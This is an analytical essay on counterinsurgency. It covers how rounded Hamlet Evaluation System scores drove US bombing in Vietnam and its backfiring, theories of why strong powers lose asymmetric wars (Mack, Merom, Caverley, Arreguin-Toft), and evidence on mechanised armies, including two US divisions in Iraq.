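The Hamlet Evaluation System began in 1967 as a population database with monthly surveys, and it was highly controversial even then (Feichtinger, *Computing Counterinsurgency*, 2022). At first, American district advisers graded each hamlet from A to E based on their own impressions. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions on the ground, so the government hired a consulting firm to design a more objective method. From July 1969 the advisers and their staff, working with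 South Vietnamese officials, answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and some quarterly. They did not collect answers for Viet Cong-controlled hamlets, about 3 per cent of the total.

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, reconstructed the calculation from old computer tapes and documents at an army base in Washington. The computer sorted most of the questions into nineteen groups. For each group, it began by treating all five ratings, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure), as equally likely. The designers had estimated how often a typical A hamlet, B hamlet and so on would give each possible answer. The computer used these estimates and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to work out how likely each rating was. It then calculated an average:

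score = 5 × P(A) + 4 × P(B) + 3 × P(C) + 2 × P(D) + 1 × P(E)

In an invented example, a group contains only one question, whether armed Viet Cong entered the hamlet that month. The designers expect the answer "no" from 90 per cent of A hamlets, 70 per cent of Bs, 50 per cent of Cs, 30 per cent of Ds and 10 per cent of Es. After a "no", the probabilities of the five ratings are 36, 28, 20, 12 and 4 per cent. The score is 3.8, which the computer rounds to 4, a B.

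The computer then combined the nineteen rounded scores, two or three at a time, until only one remained. When it combined two scores, it averaged them and rounded down. If a hamlet scored 4.7 in one group and 4.5 in another, both scores had been rounded to 5, so the combined score was 5. If the second score was 4.49, it had been rounded to 4, and the combined score was 4.

The scoring system was less scientific than it looked. To get their probabilities, the designers sent officers a survey inviting them to help design "a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Dell and Querubin think that large changes in the score reflected real changes in security, but whether a particular hamlet scored 4.49 or 4.50 was close to arbitrary.

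Air Force planners saw the hamlet scores only as whole numbers. Dell and Querubin explain in a summary for VoxEU that the computer had limited capacity, so it printed the rounded scores and did not save the unrounded ones.

Planners considered the score along with where friendly troops were, how the enemy was moving and what the commander wanted to achieve in the region. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to fresh intelligence, and regional commanders planned most of them in advance to fill a quota of flights. Planners had a great many flights to assign, and when they were unsure about a hamlet, they were more willing to spare it if it had a high score.

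### Hamlets on either side of a rounding line

The effect of bombing is hard to measure because planners tend to bomb places where insurgents are already strong, so finding more insurgents there afterwards proves little. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) had already used the hamlet data and found that bombing in September 1969 increased Viet Cong activity over the following months. To separate cause from effect, they used insurgent activity in July and August to predict where the bombs would fall. Dell and Querubin object that a hamlet with many insurgents in August would probably have had many in October even without the bombing.

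Rounding offers a way around the problem. Two hamlets with almost identical answers could fall on opposite sides of a line, so that planners saw an A for one and a B for the other. The hamlet with the lower rating usually had a higher chance of a strike:

| Line between ratings | Monthly chance of a strike just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | about 5% | about 10% |
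| B and C | about 25% | about 30% |
| C and D | about 50% | about 50% |
| D and E | about 55% | nearly 75% |

About four-fifths of the hamlets in the comparison were near the top two lines, so the results mostly concern fairly secure places. A strike here means air or artillery fire near a populated area. Dell and Querubin think that most of the difference came from aircraft, because the ratings had no immediate effect on where ground troops went.

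Before they were rated, hamlets on either side of a cutoff had experienced similar amounts of bombing and similar numbers of Viet Cong attacks going back to 1964. Local officials could hardly have pushed a hamlet over the cutoff on purpose, because they never saw the unrounded score and did not know the probabilities used to calculate it.

The most convincing check comes from 1969, when the new system was still a pilot. The computer calculated the scores that year, but nobody passed them on to the planners. Hamlets just below a cutoff received no more bombing afterwards than those just above it. If some hidden difference between the hamlets had caused the extra bombing in later years, it should have done so in 1969 too.

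Dell and Querubin found that bombing made things worse for the Americans and the Saigon government. Going from no bombing to the sample average raised the chance that a village had an active Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 per cent. It raised the chance of an active Viet Cong political organisation by 25 points. It also cut the chance that the local government regularly collected taxes by 25 points, from an average of 70 per cent. Other results point the same way:

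| Outcome | Effect of average bombing, in percentage points | Sample average |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | +15 | 19% |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | +9 | 16% |
| Viet Cong extorting money or goods from residents | +23 | 27% |
| All village committee posts filled | −21 | 84% |
| Residents taking part in non-communist civic groups | −13 | 29% |

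The guerrilla squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so an increase in them suggests that the Viet Cong gained local recruits rather than just moving units in from elsewhere. Dell and Querubin also did not find that neighbouring areas became safer. The strikes probably provoked more people to join the Viet Cong than they removed from it, although the data show only whether a squad existed, not its size.

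The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. Over the rest of the war, the share of months with strikes was only 4.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a line than in those just above it. The average hamlet was struck in 26 per cent of months, so Dell and Querubin had to multiply the differences they observed by about six to estimate the effect of average bombing. The observed gap in guerrilla squads was probably only 4 or 5 points. The figure of 27 is right only if the effect grows in proportion to the bombing, which it may not.

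The results also count against two theories from the time. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, argued in 1968 that bombing the countryside could help by driving peasants into the cities, where the government could control them. But the bombing had no clear effect on the hamlets' populations. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, wanted to ruthlessly show peasants that the government was "the wave of the future". If this had worked, people in bombed hamlets should have become more involved with the government, but they became less involved.

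The bombing probably backfired in large part because of the identification problem. It was also inaccurate, and half of the bombs from one common type of jet landed more than 447 feet from the target. In interviews with Viet Cong prisoners and defectors, volunteers were more likely than conscripts to report grievances against the government, such as the killing of a relative. The bombing might also have made people poorer and so more willing to join the Viet Cong, but Dell and Querubin found weaker evidence for this.

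### How bombing led to more bombing

When a hamlet fell just below a cutoff, planners bombed it more in the following quarter. Its security then got worse, advisers recorded the decline, and the computer gave the hamlet a lower score, which made further bombing more likely.

In the first quarter after the rating, the share of months with strikes was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a rounding threshold than for those just above it. The gap averaged 4.4 points over the whole period until the American withdrawal, so the feedback seems to have sustained it without making it much wider. Being rounded down once could mean extra bombing for a hamlet for the rest of the American war.

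Even if the advisers reported conditions accurately and the computer calculated correctly, the system would still send more bombs to places that bombing had made less secure, because the score measured how insecure a hamlet was but not why. The questionnaire included a question about whether bombs or shells had landed near the village that month, so the evidence needed to notice the problem was on the same tapes. A similar loop can arise wherever people choose targets from data that earlier strikes have affected, including with present-day targeting software.

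### The Marines and the Army

To find out whether a gentler approach would have worked better, Dell and Querubin studied the boundary between South Vietnam's two northern military regions. The Marines commanded the northernmost region until March 1970, and the Army commanded the one to its south. The Marines put small units in villages to work with local militias, and built schools and clinics. The Army relied more on large operations and heavy firepower. When the Army took over some districts from the Marines in 1967, 88 per cent of the shells it fired there had no specific target, and refugees appeared five times as fast as before.

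Within 25 kilometres of the boundary, hamlets on the Marine side had much better health care and somewhat better schooling. They were less likely to have armed Viet Cong in them, and the Viet Cong attacked them less often. The overall measure of security was 10 points better on the Marine side, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and there was no clear difference in the Viet Cong's political organisation. People in the Marine region were 16 points more likely to say they liked Americans, but this comparison uses a much wider area because only 13 surveyed hamlets were near the boundary.

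This is weaker evidence than the rounding comparison because it depends on a single boundary, and other things may have differed across it. For example, Marine officers could spend a full year with combat units, while Army officers usually spent six months. The Marine side also had more roads in colonial times. The lower number of attacks on Marines is ambiguous too, because the Army sent troops out to draw enemy fire. Still, the Viet Cong had attacked both sides of the boundary about equally before the Marines arrived, so it would be surprising if the difference in methods had no effect.

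### Measured progress and political progress

Dell and Querubin measured local effects, mainly in hamlets where an extra strike depended on a rounded score. Planners would have bombed a precisely located Viet Cong headquarters whatever the nearby hamlet's rating, so the study provides little evidence about strikes based on good intelligence. It also does not show that using the Marines' approach everywhere would have won the war or been better than staying out. Results from other wars differ. Dell and Querubin cite a study from Chechnya in which insurgent attacks declined in villages that had been shelled.

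The hamlet scores were a similarly limited measure of progress. They described conditions in one place while the Americans were still fighting for the government or paying for its army. A high score could mean that residents supported Saigon or only that enough soldiers were nearby to keep the Viet Cong away, a difference that became important when the Americans left.

In an earlier book that Dell and Querubin discuss, Daddis saw the main mistake as relying on summary statistics without asking carefully what they implied about whether the policy was working. He did not fault the data collectors' effort. Komer, who had directed the pacification programme, called Vietnam the "most extensively commented on but least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory".

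DeWees (2018), in *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem*, offers a psychological explanation, which is that people find it hard to judge what effect an attack had on an opponent, so they answer an easier question, such as what effect they wanted it to have. He suggests that AI could help by measuring fear, anger or trust in a government across a whole region for weeks after an attack, which could have been very useful in Vietnam. DeWees expects commanders to resist such measurements because they trust their own impressions more. The planners who used the hamlet scores, by contrast, were willing to use a number from a computer, but they did not check how their bombing affected it.

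## Unequal stakes: the explanation offered in 1975

The bombing of South Vietnam's hamlets probably created more guerrillas than it removed, but that does not explain why the United States withdrew when it had many more soldiers it could have sent. Mack points out that even at the peak of the ground war, the American force in Vietnam was about a quarter of 1 per cent of the American population. Hanoi could not have stopped Washington from sending several times as many soldiers. Mack thought writers on guerrilla war had mostly explained how insurgents survive, and he wanted to explain why the stronger side gives up.

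### Mack's argument

Mack begins with the fact that the weaker side cannot invade the stronger side's country. The Algerian rebels could not march on Paris, and Hanoi could not land an army in California. Even if insurgents killed every foreign soldier in their country, the foreign government could raise and send more. Insurgents can therefore win only by destroying their opponent's political capability to fight, meaning its ability to get its politicians, taxpayers and soldiers to continue the war.

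This also makes the stakes unequal. The war is "total" for the insurgents, who face occupation and have to put off nearly everything else until it is over, but "limited" for the foreign power, which will survive even if it loses. Its government cannot mobilise the whole country for such a war, because few citizens would accept that. At first it also sees no need to, since its advantage in weapons is so large that it expects to win easily.

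In a total war, hardly anyone argues about whether weapons should come before welfare. A limited war has to compete with the government's other priorities. If it drags on, it brings higher taxes, inflation and perhaps conscription, and the people who bear these burdens start asking what they are for. Soldiers also start to question the war. Mack mentions the mutinies, desertions and drug addiction among American troops in the last years in Vietnam, and the murders of officers who were too eager to send men on dangerous patrols. He also thinks people object more to brutal methods when their own survival is not at stake. The bombing of Dresden in 1945 caused little outrage in Britain, while the use of napalm in Vietnam caused widespread protest.

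Occupation tends to unite the weaker side against the foreigners, even groups with little else in common. In Algeria, French repression won the rebels a mass following that they had not managed to win themselves. Malaya was an exception, because the insurgents were Chinese and deeply divided from the Malays.

In Mack's account, killing soldiers and destroying equipment help the insurgents only if the losses cause political trouble for their opponent's government. The quarrel over the war then becomes a burden in itself, because defending the war takes up time the government needs for other things. The factions that want to leave gradually gain strength. Tet is one of his examples. He thinks leaders give in "because they have no choice", not because they have a change of heart.

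He also does not think better generals would have made much difference. If an army spreads out to control territory, insurgents can attack its small units, but if it concentrates, it leaves places unguarded. Bringing in many more troops could avoid this choice but increases opposition at home, and withdrawing some to calm the public makes the problem on the ground worse.

### Kissinger's maxim and Rosen's willingness to suffer

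Kissinger (1969) had already made part of this argument in *The Vietnam Negotiations*, which he wrote as a Harvard professor before he went to work for Nixon. He thought the Americans had lost sight of the basic maxim that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose", whereas a conventional army loses if it does not win.

Kissinger argued that American victories were worth little unless they eventually allowed the Americans to leave. The other side only had to preserve enough forces to dominate the population once the United States had tired of the war. In the villages, the government had to protect people nearly all the time (Kissinger guessed well over 90 per cent), while the other side could shake their confidence for months with an occasional assassination. He considered the ratio of enemy to American deaths irrelevant even when the figures were accurate, because Americans fighting thousands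 of miles from home had a much lower limit for "unacceptable" losses than Hanoi did.

Taken literally, the maxim overstates guerrillas' chances, since some survive for decades without getting what they want. It holds when the stronger side will eventually leave and the guerrillas can wait until then.

Rosen's *War power and the willingness to suffer* (1972) treated a side's willingness to bear losses as a critical factor alongside its power. A side that can inflict less harm than its opponent may still win if it is prepared to suffer much more. Mack adds that guerrilla leaders increase this willingness by convincing their followers that eventual victory is certain.

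### A simple model of endurance

These ideas can be turned into a rough model of endurance, which is how long a side will keep fighting, given how much it values its aim and what the war costs it. Let *V* be the value of the aim and *c* the cost of the war per year, in the same units. The side quits after *T* years, where:

*T* = *V* / *c*

In a hypothetical war, the strong side values its aim at 100 and loses 20 a year, so it quits after 5 years. The weak side is fighting for its country, so it values its aim at 1,000. It loses 50 a year and can last 20 years. The strong side does two and a half times as much damage as it suffers, but it gives up 15 years before the weak side would.

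| Situation | Strong side lasts | Weak side lasts | Who quits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 100/20 = 5 years | 1,000/50 = 20 years | Strong side |
| Strong side inflicts twice as much damage | 100/20 = 5 years | 1,000/100 = 10 years | Strong side |
| Strong side inflicts five times as much damage | 100/20 = 5 years | 1,000/250 = 4 years | Weak side |
| Strong side cuts its own costs to a fifth | 100/4 = 25 years | 1,000/50 = 20 years | Weak side |

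If the weak side values its aim ten times as highly as the strong side values its own, the strong side can outlast it only by inflicting more than ten times the damage it suffers itself. Reducing the damage it suffers works as well as inflicting more, which is one reason robots could matter in such wars.

### What the model leaves out

If both sides knew all four numbers, the strong side would never start a war that it was going to abandon after five years. It starts such a war because it is uncertain, and usually because it expects to win quickly. The model also treats *V* as a limit on total losses, including past ones. A careful government would ignore what it had already lost and ask whether another year of fighting offered a good enough chance of success. It might then carry on for a long time and quit suddenly after bad news. A limit on total losses probably describes how a public gets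 tired of a war better than it describes how a strategist would decide.

Fighting a war can also raise the stakes. Kissinger thought that whatever Vietnam had been worth in 1961, committing 500,000 Americans had made it important, because other countries would now judge American promises by what happened there. Settlers can raise the stakes too. The Europeans in Algeria and the Portuguese in Africa stood to lose everything, and they pressed their home governments to stay. Mack notes that if settlers break away and fight for themselves, as white Rhodesians did, both sides are fighting for survival and his theory no longer applies.

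In the model, one side quits, but real opponents can also bargain. France offered the Algerian nationalists some of what they had originally asked for, but by then they wanted much more. Talks over Vietnam were slow, and in 1968 the two sides spent four weeks arguing about where to meet. Kissinger explained that the South Vietnamese had learned to watch closely who was winning, so a side that seemed to be surrendering in negotiations would lose its supporters.

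The most serious omission is the possibility that the strong side may destroy the weak side before the 20 years are up. Soviet troops crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968 so quickly that the burden of fighting had no time to build up. Mack knew this. He assumed the insurgents would avoid defeat and asked what happened next, so his theory covers only insurgents who survive.

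### Merom on what democracies will tolerate

Merom argues in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003) that unequal stakes cannot explain why insurgents have done so well since 1945. Rebels in the ancient world often risked extermination, which should have made them more determined than modern rebels, yet they nearly always lost. The Kurds and Tibetans have had at least as much at stake as the Algerians did, but they have not won independence. Merom concludes that the change was on the stronger side, and in particular that many strong states were now democracies.

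A government fighting a ground war needs its citizens to tolerate both the deaths of their own soldiers and the violence those soldiers inflict on others. Merom argues that a government with less of one kind of tolerance needs more of the other. If the public will not accept many military casualties, the army has to rely on heavy firepower, which kills more civilians. Avoiding those civilian deaths requires more soldiers to take risks on foot. Modern democracies often cannot get enough of either kind of tolerance to win.

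The trouble starts when the government sends large numbers of conscripts or reservists, which gives many families a personal stake in the war. As casualties mount, the army turns to harsher methods to protect its men. Reports of brutality reach home, and a minority, often led by educated middle-class people, objects on moral grounds. If the government responds with lies or censorship, the war begins to look like a threat to democracy, and opposition grows further. Merom traces this process in the French war in Algeria and Israel's war in Lebanon, which began in 1982. In both cases the democracy was far stronger on the battlefield throughout.

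Insurgents may also take encouragement from the opposition. Merom quotes Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese officer, who said in 1995 that Hanoi's leaders had followed the American anti-war movement on the radio every day, and that this gave them confidence to hold on after defeats.

Merom chose two wars that democracies had lost, because he wanted to trace how they lost. His cases are good evidence that the process exists, but they cannot show that democracies lose more often than other states. He holds that other states are not prone to losing small wars, and that when they do lose, the main reason is usually the balance of power.

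### The Soviet Union and Portugal

The Soviet war in Afghanistan fits Merom's argument poorly. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 to support a communist government and left in February 1989. For most of that time the Soviet government had no free press to worry about, and its troops were extremely brutal. *Great Power Failure in the 'Hot Wars' of the Cold War* (Findlater, 2019), a student essay that draws on military histories, describes a scorched-earth policy from 1984 onwards. The Soviets could not drive the Afghan guerrillas, the mujahideen, out of the countryside, so they drove out the people who fed and sheltered the guerrillas. They still withdrew without achieving their aims.

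The Soviet failure in Afghanistan shows at least that a dictatorship with few scruples can lose a war of this kind. It is much weaker evidence that public opinion forced the withdrawal. Findlater thinks the Soviet Union lost the will to fight much as the United States had, with protests from bereaved mothers, students, nationalists and young men avoiding the draft. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, was relaxing censorship in the war's later years, so the country was becoming more open just as the opposition became visible. The United States and Pakistan were also arming the mujahideen, which Merom could count as a change in the balance of power.

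Portugal fits Mack's theory better. It was a dictatorship, and from 1961 it fought independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau. Ordinary Portuguese could not campaign against the war, although thousands emigrated. Mack thought the disagreement was instead within the ruling elite, where younger technocrats wanted closer ties with the European Community and saw the African wars as an obstacle. After he had finished his article, a coup overthrew the regime in the spring of 1974, and he added this to his conclusion. The new government soon stopped insisting on keeping the colonies. A dictatorship can therefore also lose the political capability to continue a war, though in Portugal this took 13 years.

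The overall record does not suggest that dictatorships have a large advantage. *The Myth of Military Myopia* (Caverley 2010) reports that democracies won 47 per cent of their foreign interventions against insurgencies between 1808 and 2002, while other states won 58 per cent. (The counts in a chart in Caverley's later book work out at 55 and 53 per cent.) On either set of figures, more than 40 per cent of the non-democracies' interventions did not end in victory. In large, mostly conventional wars, by contrast, democracies won 62 per cent of the time and other states 40 per cent.

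### Caverley on machines and the average voter

Merom's theory does not really explain why democracies keep starting these wars if they are bad at them, since voters who hate casualties could refuse to fight. Caverley's explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when somebody else bears the loss. For example, car owners with theft insurance are more likely to park on the street.

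He considers the voter in the middle of the income distribution. Richer people pay most of the tax that buys aircraft and shells. In 2005 the top fifth of earners paid 69 per cent of American federal taxes, while the middle fifth paid 9 per cent. But the middle voter or her son might have to serve as a soldier, so she will want the army to use machines in place of people wherever it can.

Machines are poor substitutes for soldiers in a counterinsurgency, where somebody has to guard the villages and get to know the people in them. But a voter who pays little for a war may think it worth fighting even with a small chance of winning. Caverley argues that Johnson's administration knew a strategy with more men on the ground would be more effective in Vietnam, but chose firepower because that was what voters would accept. The more common explanation is that Westmoreland and the Army stuck to the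 methods they were used to.

Polls from June 1965 partly support him. About 80 per cent of Americans doubted that air power alone could stop North Vietnamese infiltration or were unsure about it, but 58 per cent wanted to continue bombing the North. Only 23 per cent wanted to take the ground war there. Those polled do not seem to have been fooled about what bombing could do.

The polls are less helpful in explaining why people preferred bombing. In a 1967 survey cited in Caverley's *Democratic Militarism*, 44 per cent of Americans said the war had affected their lives, and more of them mentioned inflation than casualties. But when asked what troubled them most about the war, 31 per cent mentioned casualties or killing and 7 per cent mentioned rising costs. A wish to keep American soldiers alive would explain the support for bombing about as well as a theory based on who pays the taxes.

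France in Algeria seems to fit the theory too. Between 1955 and 1957, French troop numbers there rose two and a half times, while spending rose about eightfold. Exemptions kept most of the middle class out of the army. In September 1957, 51 per cent of French respondents called Algeria the country's most important problem, but only 9 per cent called it the most important problem for themselves and their families. That figure comes from Merom's book, and it makes his own account a little harder to believe, because he expects mobilisation to make people feel that the war affects them personally.

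A reviewer for ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security, objects that dictators can also shift the burden of war onto the poor, by taxing them or forcing them into the army, and so may be even more willing to fight than democracies are. This is a good reason not to treat the problem as special to democracies, but it doesn't weaken Caverley's explanation of why democracies prefer machines.

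In the endurance model, Caverley's machines lower *c* for the voters who matter most, so the country can fight for longer, but they may also make it less likely to win. A democracy could then fight for many years without making progress and without facing much protest. In September 2011, after a decade of war, half of Americans said that the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan had made very little difference to their lives.

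### Inferring resolve from the result

Any war is easy to explain by unequal stakes once it is over. One can infer from the American withdrawal from Vietnam that the Americans cared less, and from Hanoi's persistence that it cared more. Merom calls this a tautological trap, because the only evidence for each side's resolve is the outcome it is supposed to explain.

The endurance model can have the same problem. About twenty communists died for each American in Vietnam, and the United States had roughly ten times the population that Mueller estimated for the communist side. Relative to population, communist losses were therefore about 200 times as heavy. Since Hanoi outlasted Washington, the model implies that Hanoi valued its aim at least 200 times as much as Washington valued its own. That figure is derived only from the relative death tolls and the fact that Hanoi won, so it is not an independent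 measure of resolve.

Avoiding the trap requires evidence about the stakes from before the war ended, and some exists for Vietnam. The United States sent a tiny share of its population, while Hanoi kept sending men south after losses that would have stopped nearly any other country. Both facts were visible by about 1969, when nobody knew who would win. They are imperfect measures of how much people cared, because a government can conscript unwilling men. They would also have been of little use in 1965, when Johnson had to decide whether to send troops.

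Resolve is also hard to separate from the balance of power. Merom observes that several nations under Soviet rule demanded independence only when the Soviet system was collapsing. They had presumably wanted it earlier but seen no chance of getting it. People's willingness to suffer for a cause depends partly on whether they think they can succeed, so a stronger opponent can weaken their resolve without changing what is at stake.

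Mack offered a framework for studying these wars rather than a model to test, and he thought there were too few of them for statistics. Larisa Deriglazova, a Russian historian, later did a statistical analysis using two databases of conflicts. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of her *Great Powers, Small Wars*, the data supported the idea that strong states lose because their political will erodes. The reviewer was less impressed by her case studies, which compared Britain's many colonial wars with the single American war in Iraq.

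Mack did make two predictions, which are a more useful test. In 1974 he wrote that the only question left for Portugal in its African colonies and Britain in Northern Ireland was when and how to withdraw. He was right about Portugal. In Northern Ireland, the British Army had been on the streets since 1969, and the Irish Republican Army (IRA) was fighting to end British rule. The army's operation there lasted until 2007, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom.

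A defender of the theory could reasonably say that Britain had more at stake in Northern Ireland than in an ordinary colony, because most people there wanted to remain British, and that its losses were low enough to bear for decades. But Mack knew about the Protestant majority and discussed its likely resistance, and he still expected the British to leave.

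## What comparisons of hundreds of wars found

Mack thought there were too few wars between strong and weak sides for statistics. Later researchers found more cases by going further back in time. Arreguin-Toft studied nearly 200 asymmetric wars fought between 1800 and 1998. The strong side won 88 per cent of those fought in the first half of the nineteenth century, but only 49 per cent in the second half of the twentieth.

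States also became less successful against insurgencies. Lyall and Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers defeated about 81 per cent of the insurgencies they faced before the First World War and 40 per cent of those they faced after it. For other states, the share fell from 80 to 33 per cent.

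Both sets of figures depend on what counts as failure. Arreguin-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, which probably lowers its success rate most in the most recent period. Lyall and Wilson leave out unfinished wars, but a draw counts as a failure in these percentages. Their example of a draw is Colombia's deal with the M-19 guerrillas, who gave up their weapons and became a political party. Draws have made up a growing share of outcomes since the 1960s, so a fall in the success rate to 40 per cent does not mean that insurgents won the other 60 per cent of the wars.

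Arreguin-Toft's measure of power also gives some odd results. Because it multiplies population by the size of the armed forces, it counts Japan as the weak side in its victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, although Japan had a modern army and navy. His list also records Spain's war against Cuban rebels from 1895 to 1898 as a win for the strong side, though Spain lost the island in 1898 when the United States intervened.

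Guerrilla war is also not an especially good way for rebels to win. Balcells and Kalyvas (2017), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, compared different kinds of civil war and found that governments tend to win irregular ones, while rebels are more likely to win conventional ones. Irregular wars also last longer and harm more civilians. This is compatible with the decline, because governments could be doing worse than in 1850 and still usually do better against guerrillas than against a rebel army. It also matters that most governments in civil wars are fighting at home and cannot withdraw.

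### Whether the strategies match

Arreguin-Toft thinks the way the two sides' strategies fit together decides an asymmetric war. He calls a strategy direct if it is meant to destroy the opponent's capacity to fight by attacking or blocking its armed forces, and indirect if it is meant to destroy the opponent's will. A weak side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war. A strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, usually by attacking civilians.

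| | Weak side defends directly | Weak side fights as guerrillas |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong side attacks directly** | Strong side should win (Sudan, 1896–99) | Weak side should win (the American Army's search operations in Vietnam) |
| **Strong side uses barbarism** | Weak side should win (the bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68) | Strong side should win (the end of the Boer War) |

When both sides fight directly, nothing protects the weak side from the other's greater power. The war drags on if guerrillas avoid an army that seeks battle. Arreguin-Toft accepts Mack's account of what then happens in the strong country, but thinks it applies only when victory takes unexpectedly long.

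Barbarism can defeat guerrillas because they depend on civilians for food, information and recruits. Britain put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than all the soldiers killed on both sides. Arreguin-Toft does not recommend barbarism. He thinks it always backfires if the aim is long-term political control, and cites the French victory in Algiers as an example.

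Strong sides won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides took the same approach, direct or indirect, but weak sides won 63 per cent of the wars in which the approaches differed. Wars with different approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7. Foreign help does not seem to explain why weak sides won more of these wars, since weak sides without it were still three times as likely to win when the approaches differed as when they were the same.

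He explains the trend by arguing that armies copied whatever had worked nearby. After 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and the European powers built forces for fast tank warfare. Revolutionaries in Algeria, Vietnam and elsewhere copied Mao's long guerrilla campaign in China. The share of mismatched wars rose from 6 per cent in 1800–1849 to 22 per cent after 1950.

That increase is too small to explain much of the decline. If strong sides had always won 76 per cent of matched wars and 37 per cent of mismatched ones, the change in the mix would have lowered their overall success rate from about 74 to about 67 per cent, but it fell from 88 to 49 per cent. Only 8 of the 36 recent wars where it is known whether the strategies matched were mismatched, so most of the strong sides' defeats must have come in matched wars, even if they lost all eight of the others.

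The figures also imply that only about 22 wars in the two centuries were mismatched, so classifying a few of them differently could change the result. Classification was often difficult. Arreguin-Toft divides Vietnam into four simultaneous contests, thinks the United States won two of them, and then has to give the whole war a single label. Where strategies changed over time, he uses the last combination, which is why the Boer War counts as matched.

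His rule for classifying bombing is a little circular. A bombing campaign that kills civilians counts as barbarism if the attacker continues after its own assessments have cast serious doubt on whether the bombing works. Failing campaigns are therefore more likely to be put in the category he expects to fail. He also says that the statistics can show only a correlation, and that historical cases are needed to confirm the theory.

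### Armies that stopped living off the land

Lyall and Wilson blame the mechanization of armies. Until the First World War, most armies bought, requisitioned or looted much of their food and fodder from the people around them. These armies were often brutal, but they constantly had to deal with the inhabitants, so they learned the language and found out who was feuding with whom. They were also mostly infantry, who could be spread out among the villages.

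A mechanised army needs fuel and spare parts that it cannot find locally, so it brings its supplies from home and lives on large bases. Many of its soldiers drive, repair or guard vehicles. The rest can cover a lot of ground quickly but rarely stay anywhere long. Local people have little reason to risk their lives by talking to soldiers who will soon leave.

This makes the identification problem worse. An army that cannot tell insurgents from other people punishes both, and someone who is likely to suffer either way may be safer with the insurgents. Such an army removes fewer fighters and provokes more people to join. It also takes longer to notice what is going wrong, because the people who could tell it are not speaking to it.

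Lyall and Wilson begin with railways, which let armies depend a little less on the local population from the 1870s onwards. Armies that used railways did somewhat worse against insurgents than armies that only foraged, though the evidence for this is weak. For the period after 1917, they sort armies into four groups by the number of soldiers per tank or other armoured vehicle. The least mechanised group had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised had between 11 and 108.

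They then estimated how mechanisation was related to the chance of winning, holding constant factors such as the type of government, the terrain and whether the insurgents had foreign help. Going from the least to the most mechanised group cut the expected chance of victory by about half, with a wide range of uncertainty, from 7 to 89 per cent. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters in a war won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103.

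Several of their other results bear on the explanations for Vietnam:

| Factor | Result |
|---|---|
| Foreign help for insurgents | Both aid and a refuge across the border cut the state's expected chance of winning by 87 per cent after 1917 |
| Being a foreign occupier | No clear effect before 1918, but a 59 per cent lower chance afterwards |
| Share of world military and economic power | Went with victory before 1918, but not clearly afterwards |
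| Democracy | Went with defeat only after 1945, and stable democracies as a group did not stand out |
| Mountainous terrain | No clear effect |

The results on democracy support Merom only weakly. The results on occupation and power fit the idea that the politics of these wars changed as well as the armies. In the nineteenth century, being foreign did not noticeably hurt an army's chances, and being powerful helped.

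Something else that changed after 1917, such as the spread of nationalism or mass media, might be the real cause. Lyall and Wilson tried to rule this out by comparing armies within the same decade, and the more mechanised ones still did worse. They got similar results after allowing for region, countries with unusually good or bad records, and newly independent states.

The measure is less convincing because it describes a country's whole army before the war, so a state with thousands of tanks counts as highly mechanised even if it sends only infantry. Helicopters are a more direct measure, but states may send them to the wars that are hardest to win. Some of the estimated ranges include falls of more than 100 per cent, which is impossible for a probability, so the effect sizes are only rough.

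### Two American divisions in Iraq

Statistics on whole armies cannot show whether soldiers in vehicles learn less, so Lyall and Wilson compared two neighbouring American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanised unit in the US Army, while the 101st Airborne Division, under Major General David Petraeus, was among the least.

| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
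|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Population of the area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Patrols per day | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests per day | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th Infantry covers a task force of 35,000 that included the division, so the gap in patrols per soldier was larger than it appears in the table. The division's commanders used armoured vehicles to impress people and scare them out of joining the insurgents. One soldier from the 101st said that nobody can make eye contact at 20 or 30 miles an hour.

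The 101st handed out the number of an anonymous telephone line and made formal arrangements with tribal leaders. Tips from local informants rose from none in May 2003 to about 150 a week by September and about 370 a week by January 2004. By autumn 2003 the division was regularly using tips to find weapons and particular people. Between 40 and 90 of its patrols each day went out with Iraqi forces, who knew the language.

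The 4th Infantry arrested nearly 10,000 people. The Army's inspector general found that it was "grabbing whole villages" because its soldiers could not tell who mattered. Some of its soldiers took insurgents' relatives hostage. The division faced more attacks per day than any other American army division, and the attacks increased after the summer of 2003. The 101st faced about five a day, compared with an average of 25 for the army's divisions in Iraq.

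The boundary between the two divisions' areas was a river that ran through the small city of Sharqat. The 101st regularly patrolled the eastern half on foot, while the 4th Infantry occasionally drove through the western half. As the western half became more lawless, the mayor asked the Americans to put the whole city under the 101st. The occupation authority refused because it did not want to set a precedent.

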